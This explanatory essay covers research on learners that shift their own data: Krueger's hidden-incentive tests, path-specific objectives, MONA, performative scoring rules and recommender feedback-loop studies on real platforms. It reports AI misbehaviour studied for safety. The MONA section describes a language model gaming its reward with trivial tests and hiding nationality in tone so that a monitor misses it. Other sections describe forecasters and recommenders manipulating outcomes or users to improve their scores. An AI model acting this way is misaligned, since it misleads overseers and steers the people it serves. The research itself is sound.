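Giving help to whole schools would also make its effects easier to test. A state could randomly choose which struggling schools receive extra resources first, and comparing schools would capture any effect that helping one student had on classmates. In 2014, the US Department of Education used this design to test early warning systems rather than extra resources, in a trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe. It covered 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and roughly half the schools adopted a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but there was no effect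 on suspensions or low grades. The trial was too short to show whether more students would eventually graduate.

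## Tests of whether a learner exploits the shift it causes

Wisconsin's dropout scores may have changed which students graduated, but training did not reward the model for any such change. The developers fitted each model to records of earlier students, whose outcomes its scores could no longer affect. A learner can therefore cause a shift without being trained to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues designed three experiments to test which training methods teach a learner to exploit its influence.

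"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a classifier would score better by memorising the test set, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

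A news recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict. If training scores each recommendation only by the click that follows, it doesn't reward the recommender for influencing who visits next week, so the incentive stays hidden. The recommender may still change its readers by accident. Rewarding it for keeping readers' tastes fixed is a different approach, which would penalise it whenever a good argument changed someone's mind.

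It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small, its training was too short, or it was unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore made two of their tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A wrong prediction that makes the next target easier

In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers every round and has no inputs. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly 0.

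A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but removes σ² from the next round's error on the first. If σ² is 1, a learner that keeps making this wrong prediction has a total error of about 1.25 per round, compared with 2 for a learner that always predicts 0.

Plain gradient descent almost never found this strategy. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current round's numbers, and by then the previous prediction has already fixed the variance, so it only pushes the second prediction towards 0.

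Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate by training many learners in parallel. After every interval of T rounds, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes every learner's settings. In this experiment, it ranked learners by their error in the last round of the interval. A learner that had predicted above 0.5 one round earlier had an easier target in that last round, so it was more likely to be copied.

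Learners in large populations often failed the test under this method. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with larger populations, which contain more outliers. The error measure was the same as before, so a developer who checked only it would have had no warning.

### A dilemma against one's past self

The second test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous action, which it cannot see.

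| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and lowers it by a full point in the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. But the designers give future rewards no weight, so the agent is meant to defect, and cooperation counts as a failure. They test for this because developers might rely on short-sightedness as a safeguard, since an agent trained only on present reward should have nothing to gain from shifting its future data.

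Agents trained with REINFORCE learned to defect, as intended. REINFORCE is a standard method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many agents cooperated, again mostly in large populations with short intervals.

One explanation is that the outer layer of training optimizes reward over a longer horizon than the inner one. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over T rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon is the cause.

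Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it evaluated agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five agents cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table continues their example until the population settles, with the best agent replacing the worst after each round.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement |
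|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, ½ | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −½ | defects, ½ | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | defects, −½ | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

After round 5 all five agents cooperate again. Defectors do better for two rounds, but an agent that defects now usually defected in the previous round too, and its score reflects both actions, so a single round's reward is enough to favour cooperators. The example shows why cooperation persists but not how it starts. If all five agents began by defecting, the first to cooperate would score −1 and be replaced.

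### Why Q-learning kept cooperating

The same correlation can mislead a single agent with no outer layer of training. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. When the agent gives no weight to future rewards, each estimate is the average of the rewards that followed that action. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate 90 percent of the time and picked at random otherwise.

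If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But an agent with a settled habit mostly repeats its previous action, so most of its defections follow defection and earn −½, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0.

Suppose the agent has been cooperating. Its occasional random defections earn ½ each, which slowly raises the estimate for defecting until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, and the agent starts to defect. The first defection earns ½ and the rest earn −½, so the estimate for defecting soon falls back below the estimate for cooperating. The agent then returns to cooperating, which earns −1 the first time and 0 after that. The two estimates stay close together, and the agent spends most of its time cooperating.

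This happened in three of the first five runs. Both estimates stayed around −0.07, and the agents cooperated in 80 to 90 percent of rounds. These figures are consistent, because an agent that cooperates in a share *p* of rounds earns *p*/2 − ½ on average, which is −0.07 when *p* is 0.86.

The agent's habit is a confounder because it influences both the present action and the previous one, which accounts for much of the reward. The agent estimates the reward conditional on its action when it should estimate the action's causal effect on the reward. If it could see its previous action, it could keep separate estimates for the two rows of the table, and defecting would score half a point higher in both.

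In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. The researchers had started each agent with one invented memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −½, and had set its initial previous action to cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents of this kind where rewards may depend directly on the agent's policy. They showed that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are the best available given that the agent follows it. In some cases the agent normally cannot converge at all. Always cooperating is not ratifiable in the dilemma, because a cooperator could gain half a point by defecting. This fits the way Krueger's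 agents kept switching.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. That would help an agent meant to find the best long-run policy, but it would be a mistake in Krueger's test, because population-based training reveals the incentive by comparing whole policies.

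### A simulated news feed

The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that reader's type then grows in proportion to its interest in the top article, so readers of that type visit more often. Their interest in that type of article also increases slightly, whether or not the reader clicked on it.

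Each visit raises a type's loyalty by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and the chance of a visit grows exponentially with loyalty. Over a hundred visits, a type with an interest of 0.8 gains 2.4 in loyalty, which makes it about eleven times as likely to visit relative to a type whose loyalty has not changed. In most runs, a single type made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred rounds.

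Because Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, plain training caused drift too. They tested whether population-based training would increase it. They trained twenty recommenders, each on its own copy of the site, and every ten rounds replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster than under plain training. Readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started.

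A more accurate recommender shifts its readers more whichever way it is trained, because it keeps showing them their favourite topic, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Below 60 percent accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than plain training. Above 60 percent it caused more, which they interpret as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

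The threshold is hard to interpret because accuracy is partly a result of the shift. Recommending is easier once the audience has narrowed to one type of reader with strong tastes, so high-accuracy runs will tend to be those in which the audience changed a lot. The finding also depends on the settings. It held when the initial audience was roughly even and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

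### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy after every round. If there are more copies than rounds between selection steps, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

When agents in the dilemma swap places, the benefit of cooperating passes to another agent. Suppose a cooperator and a defector swap every round. The cooperator arrives where the other has just defected and gets −1, while the defector arrives where the other has just cooperated and gets ½. Without swapping, the cooperator would have scored 0 and the defector −½, so swapping reverses their ranking and selection favours defectors. Swapping also breaks the correlation that misled the Q-learning agents, and none of them settled on cooperation once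 the researchers used it.

Context swapping reduced failures in both simple tests to nearly the level of plain training, except in small populations with very short intervals between selections. With ten agents and selection after every round, up to 20 percent of actions were still cooperative.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the site did not noticeably reduce the extra drift in the news feed. The copies start with the same readers, but each audience then develops differently, so a recommender that suits one may be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for such cases. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping slowed learning at first, which kept early drift small. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. They also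 note that learners eventually return to copies they have influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

### Leaving the shift out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing what counts as success. They call part of the environment delicate if designers cannot easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it could do harm. Readers' interests are an example. The learner gets credit only for effects on its reward that do not pass through the delicate part:

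score of action *a* = reward if the learner takes *a* while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

One example is an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because its objective removes only the reward for causing the change, not the reward for responding to it.

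In Krueger's dilemma, this would mean scoring every action as if it had followed the same previous action. Defecting would then always score half a point more than cooperating, and selection would no longer favour cooperators.

In the news feed, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that population-based training used to choose recommenders, replacing the readers' actual interests with one of three substitutes: their initial interests, interests simulated under random recommendations, or interests in which each type's favourite topic grew slightly stronger every round. All three reduced the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time. The mix of readers changed as fast as before, which the researchers intended because they considered it legitimate to win loyalty by giving good service.

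Much of the drift in interests remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes an environment safe only if influence without an incentive is harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They argue that earlier proposals, including context swapping, implicitly rely on this condition.

The method also requires knowing how readers would have developed otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine the path-specific effects used in the score. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate these effects because they had a simulator. A real news site would have to rely on assumptions about its readers' psychology instead.

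### Judging each step by its expected usefulness

A designer may want an agent that plans ahead but has no reason to set up later rewards in unintended ways. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. The agent is trained to choose each action based only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happens afterwards.

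"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" reports experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in tasks where the model's first output became part of the input to its second. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the first step credit for later reward, taught the model to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

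In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

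The ban on using outcomes mattered. When the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result, the hidden signals came back. The model being trained had learned to influence the frozen copy.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that simply lists the expected answers. It also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval, and it rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues judged in January 2025 that systems at the time probably did not need MONA. Krueger's results suggest another limit, which the MONA experiments did not test. If a developer trains many models this way and keeps those with the highest total reward, the selection could favour the multi-step strategies that training no longer rewards.

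### Scoring rules when forecasts change outcomes

These remedies all restrict what a learner gets credit for. Forecasters have traditionally relied on the scoring rule instead. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. Squared error is strictly proper as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without that condition. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

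f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6 percent and the expected error falls to 0.054. Like the fundraising forecaster, the AI therefore scores best by exaggerating.

No scoring rule avoids this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which exactly one forecast would prove accurate but another scores better. This can happen even when the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast. If the response is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

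For squared error with two outcomes and a straight-line response, the inaccuracy is easy to calculate. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, it misses the actual probability by

α × |*p* − ½|

where α is the change in the outcome's probability per unit change in the forecast. If α is 0.2 and a forecast of 30 percent would come true, the best-scoring forecast is about 23 percent, and the event then happens about 29 percent of the time. Weak influence therefore produces modest errors, but they grow as forecasts move away from even odds.

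With only two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but accuracy then becomes exponentially more important for some probabilities than for others. A forecaster might earn millions for precision near two thirds and a few cents for precision near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

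As in the lender's case, plain retraining avoids the problem because it leaves out steering. The newspaper's AI would move towards a forecast of 10 percent if it started below 60 percent, and towards 90 percent if it started above. Both forecasts are accurate, and the starting point rather than the score determines which one the public gets.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each response to the forecast. For example, an epidemiologist could predict infections with and without social distancing. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

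The forecaster can still reduce its error by influencing which response people choose. Suppose a company will run whichever of two campaigns looks more likely to succeed, and the true chances are 50 percent for A and 25 percent for B. An honest forecaster leads the company to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A a 20 percent chance and reports B honestly, the company chooses B. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected error falls to 0.19. The company never runs A, so the false forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out such manipulation in general.

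Their remedy starts by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the actual probability. The first part measures inaccuracy and the second how unpredictable the outcome is. A forecaster scored only on an estimate of the first gains nothing by making the world more predictable. For the newspaper, announcing a certain run would then be worse than any of the three accurate forecasts. But the estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a newspaper cannot observe the same bank twice.

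*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead makes two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and the company acts on the most favourable forecast for each campaign. If one forecaster gives A a 20 percent chance and the other honestly gives 50, the company runs A. The liar's expected error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar gets the lower score. If both lie, either could gain by telling the truth. Steering the company towards a campaign that is easier to predict helps both forecasters equally, so the subtraction cancels the benefit. In Hudson's toy experiments, training with these scores also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

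### From toy tests to current models

Krueger's tests show that an outer layer of selection can change what a learner does, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The recommender was a small network with one hidden layer, and the strongest effects in the simple tests came from large populations. A company that picks the best of five versions of its recommender applies much weaker selection. It may still favour a version that changed its users if each version has had its own group of users and the company compares the versions after months of use. Scoring every version on new users would remove that advantage.

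Hudson lists ways other than selection that a trained model might come to steer the outcomes it predicts. A model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, taking into account the effect of publishing it. Or a model trained entirely on historical data might generalise badly once it is in use and its predictions can change events.

The MONA experiments are closer to current practice because they used a real language model and a common kind of training. They show that such a model can learn to shape its own later input when training rewards it for the result. But the researchers chose tasks in which doing this would increase the reward, and in the programming task they told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. Research on chatbots trained on users' approval can test whether the same thing happens when the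 reward comes from people.

A developer could run Krueger's simple tests on a new training method before using it. A failure would be a clear warning, but a pass is weaker evidence. Q-learning passed the dilemma every time from an ordinary start and failed only when the researchers gave it an invented memory.

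## Recommender systems: simulated feedback loops and measurements on real platforms

In Krueger's simulated news feed, the researchers programmed the readers to change. Finding out whether people on real platforms also change is harder, because a recommender's own choices shape nearly all the data it collects.

*Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a streaming platform that orders its videos by predicted watch time. A video with a high prediction goes near the top of the page, where more people notice and watch it. If the platform then trains its next model on that viewing, a prediction that was too high can seem correct because it raised the video's watch time.

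### Three explanations for the same clicks

Suppose a news site's readers click its politics article on 20 percent of visits in January and 30 percent in June. The recommender could have caused the rise in at least three ways.

The recommender may have changed the article's exposure. In January politics was in the second slot, and by June the recommender had moved it to the top, where any article gets 50% more clicks.

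The rise could also come from selection, meaning a change in who stays. Suppose half of January's visits came from politics fans, who click 35 percent of the time, and half from other readers, who click 5 percent of the time. If four in five of the other readers stop visiting, fans make up five sixths of the visits and the average click rate rises to 30 percent. This is covariate shift, because the mix of visitors has changed while each group's tastes have stayed the same.

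Or the same readers may see politics in the same slot and want it more than they used to, which is concept shift. The site's overall click rate is 30 percent in all three cases, but two other measurements would distinguish the cases.

| Cause of the rise | June click rate with politics in the second slot | Change in each remaining reader's click rate, same slot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | none |
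| Selection | 30% | none |
| Changed wants | 30% | up |

Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar classification, in which a "sampling" loop changes who appears in the data, an "individual" loop changes the people themselves, and a "model" loop occurs when earlier predictions determine which data the next model gets. They note that several loops can operate at once.

### Two videos and one top slot

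Exposure alone can bias a recommender's estimate of what people like. Suppose a platform happens to start with video A in the top slot, which 90 percent of viewers notice, and video B in the second, which 45 percent notice. Among viewers who notice each video, 30 percent click on A and 40 percent click on B.

A then gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent of viewers, and B from 0.45 × 0.4 = 18 percent. A recommender that treats clicks as preferences will rate A higher, leave it on top, and collect more data of the same kind. If the platform had started with B on top, B would have got 36 percent and A 13.5 percent. Whichever item starts on top therefore stays there, and data from more viewers would only increase the recommender's confidence in that order.

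The recommender compared A's click rate in the top slot with B's in the second slot, but it needed to compare them in the same slot. Dividing each click rate by the chance that viewers noticed the slot corrects for this, giving 0.27/0.9 = 0.3 for A and 0.18/0.45 = 0.4 for B. The platform can't observe who noticed which video, but it could swap the videos on a random 5 percent of visits. On those visits, A gets clicks 13.5 percent of the time in the second slot, half its rate in the top slot. B would therefore get about 36 percent in the top slot, twice its usual 18 percent and more than A's 27 percent.

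This calculation assumes that a slot has the same effect on every video. If people notice B's picture anywhere on the page, moving B up helps it less, and doubling its click rate gives too high an estimate.

### Recommendations as treatments

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. It uses propensity weighting to correct for the missing responses, as an analyst can do with patrol records.

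To test the weighting, the researchers needed to know every rating, including the missing ones. They took real ratings of 1,683 films by 944 people, used a model to fill in the gaps, and treated the completed set as the truth. They then revealed about 5 percent of the ratings, imitating people's tendency to rate mostly films they like. A four- or five-star rating was 64 times as likely to be revealed as a one-star rating.

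Two of the predictors evaluated on this data each got roughly one rating in forty wrong. One predicted five stars for some films that deserved one star, and the other predicted five stars for some films that deserved four.

| Films the predictor overrated | True average error (stars) | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

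The unweighted estimate makes the worse predictor look about sixteen times better than its rival, because the worse predictor's mistakes are four times as large but only a sixty-fourth as likely to appear in the data.

Weighting also improved a recommender trained on real song ratings from Yahoo. The training data were more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, and the test data came from 5,400 users who had each rated ten songs chosen at random. The average squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. In another test, 290 online workers shopped for a coat, then rated coats they had looked at and coats chosen at random. The error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. Schnabel's team had to estimate the propensities in both tests because people had chosen what to rate. For the songs, they could also use a small sample of the random ratings.

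Weighting can't remove any influence the recommender has already had on people's tastes, and clicks can differ from what people say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from the timelines of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Compared with the latest tweets from accounts the users followed, Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, but users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, though it may also have shown them more tweets they already agreed with.

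### Simulated users with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a recommender that repeatedly trains on clicks without correcting for exposure. The 100 simulated users never leave and their tastes never change, so exposure is the only one of the three effects that can occur.

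Ten new items arrive in every round, and each user picks one item they haven't had before. The user multiplies each item's appeal by its rank to the power −0.8 and picks the item with the highest result. The item ranked second must be about 1.7 times as appealing as the one ranked first to be picked over it, and the item ranked tenth must be 6.3 times as appealing.

The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender considered most similar, and measured their overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Similar people should choose some of the same items, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When a recommender trained only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When it trained after ten rounds and again in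 each of the next 90, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal level, without a corresponding gain in how much users valued what they chose. This happened with all four practical methods tested, including a plain popularity ranking and one that used friends' choices.

A likely mechanism is that a user picks an item partly because it ranks high, and the recommender treats the choice as evidence of the user's taste and recommends whatever other people who picked that item chose next. In a preliminary trial, weighting reduced the overlap and raised the value users got, as one would expect if the cause was mistaking the effect of exposure for preference. Users who lost the most value relative to the ideal also tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour, so the average understates the loss for people with unusual tastes.

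The lack of benefit is partly due to another assumption, that the simulated users already know, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them. A recommender can help by moving good items to where users will pick them, but users can learn little from it. It might help much more on a site with millions of unfamiliar songs. The findings depend less on the exact effect of rank, since Chaney and colleagues got the same results with other formulas.

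### Simulated interests that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied changing wants instead. Their single simulated user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50 percent when μ is 0 and 73 percent when it is 1. A click adds δ to the interest, and seeing the item without clicking subtracts δ. On average, each showing therefore changes the interest by

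δ × (2 × click probability − 1)

If δ is positive, a user's interest tends to move further from zero. With δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, showing the item 500 times would raise the click probability from 73 percent to about 99 percent, ignoring random variation. For a user who started at −1, the click probability would fall from 27 percent to less than 1 percent.

Jiang and colleagues prove two general results about repeated exposure. Roughly, if an interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when below it, it will eventually pass any limit. If its steps are also limited in size, and at extreme values they move it further outwards on average by at least some fixed amount, it will go to one extreme and stay there.

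The first result covers so many cases that it has little practical meaning. It applies even when δ is negative, so that clicking on a topic makes the user slightly tired of it. The user's interest is then pulled back towards zero and might stay near it for a lifetime, but a long enough run of luck would eventually carry it past any limit. The second result doesn't cover such a user. Jiang's team drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and stated that every interest would go to an extreme and stay there, but by their own formula this holds only for the items with a positive δ.

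The simulations compared recommenders that showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. A recommender that was given the user's exact interests and always showed the favourites caused faster drift in those interests than two bandit algorithms that learned them from clicks. Random recommendations caused the least drift, but still some. Adding a little noise to the recommender that was given the interests sped up the drift, because it then sometimes showed items that clicks reinforced more strongly. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

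Adding new items helped only if the recommender showed them. With five new items per step, the drift stopped under Thompson sampling, the method described earlier for bandits. It continued under the recommender that had access to the user's interests, because that one kept showing the old items it ranked highest.

### Moving search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured exposure on real search pages without the search companies' help. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that, for each of their everyday searches, randomly chose an arrangement of the page and applied it before the page appeared. From September 2023 to January 2024, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

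| Change in order on Google | Click rate before | Click rate after | Share of clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 43% | 24% | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | 43% | 16% | 63% |
| Second result moved to third place | about 15% | about 9% | 39% |

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so a search engine that ranked by raw clicks would have kept that result first, as in the example with two videos. Google's order still carried information about relevance, since its first choice got more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did when the extension put them there.

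The effect of position is close to what the simulation of fixed tastes assumed. Chaney and colleagues multiplied an item's appeal by 0.57 in second place, and the first search result kept 56 percent of its clicks when moved to second place. The numbers are not exactly comparable, since one weights a choice and the other counts clicks, but the assumed effect doesn't seem exaggerated.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for a platform's ability to change what its users do. They show that the effect of a result's position on clicks gives a lower bound on this power, provided that what one user sees doesn't affect another. A platform can usually do more than swap two results. The first result got 66 percent fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with a shopping box and advertisements than when it was at the top of a page with neither. The European Commission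 fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in similar ways.

The researchers contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The method also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how people behave in later searches. Under that assumption, it isolates the effect of exposure, but it doesn't measure any lasting change in habits.

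### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in opinion. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each political side, and a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. In the fourth experiment, participants watched an assigned sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme.

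The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little or no effect on their policy views, their trust in the media or their hostility towards the other party. The opening video did affect the views of political moderates, so the surveys could detect some persuasion.

However, the difference between the two recommenders was fairly small. The slant followed the last video watched, so someone who clicked at random would have seen only about half a video more from the opening video's side over four or five choices. Sessions were also short, averaging 23 minutes according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The results are evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalises most people in an evening. Liu's team say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people.

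### Seven weeks on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that a feed can change people. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. They paid participants to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

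About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between parties changed noticeably.

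Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election tested only switching the algorithm off, and it also found no effect on political attitudes.

Gauthier's team suggest that this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. The team estimated that these people's chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who hadn't switched. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

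Weighting clicks by position would not account for this form of auto-induced shift. A recommender may prompt a user to follow an account, and the follow then affects what the user sees for as long as it lasts. It still looks like good evidence of taste because following is the user's own choice.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who kept the default in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The shift in opinion also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The study covered only X in 2023, and another platform's algorithm might promote different content or have no political effect.

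### Drift that an experiment could miss

The field evidence supports the simulations' assumption that position strongly affects clicks, but support for their assumptions about changing tastes is weaker. The experiment on X found a real change in people, but it doesn't show that interests reinforce themselves, as they do in Jiang's model. A user might move 0.12 standard deviations in the first week and then stop.

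A slow drift could also go undetected. If a feed shifted opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week, no experiment lasting 23 minutes could detect it. After seven weeks the shift would be 0.07, and an experiment as precise as the one on X would find a significant effect only a little more than a third of the time. If the drift continued at that pace for a year, it would reach 0.52, more than four times the effect on X.

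Jiang and colleagues cite a study of longer records from the film site MovieLens, which found that the films the site recommended and the films users rated both became less varied over time. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the recommender contributed.

Running the same experiments for longer would not be enough, because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. X's model still learns from everyone else's clicks, and people who post still write for the same audience. If a feed makes angry posts more popular and more people then write them, participants on both feeds see those posts, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure the increase. Selection is also hard to study this way. The X experiment paid people to keep using their assigned feed, so we can't tell from it which users would otherwise have left.

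The simulations can include all of this, but their results depend largely on rules about behaviour that nobody has measured well. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the sign of δ determines whether an interest keeps reinforcing itself or corrects itself. Real people probably tire of some topics and get drawn into others.

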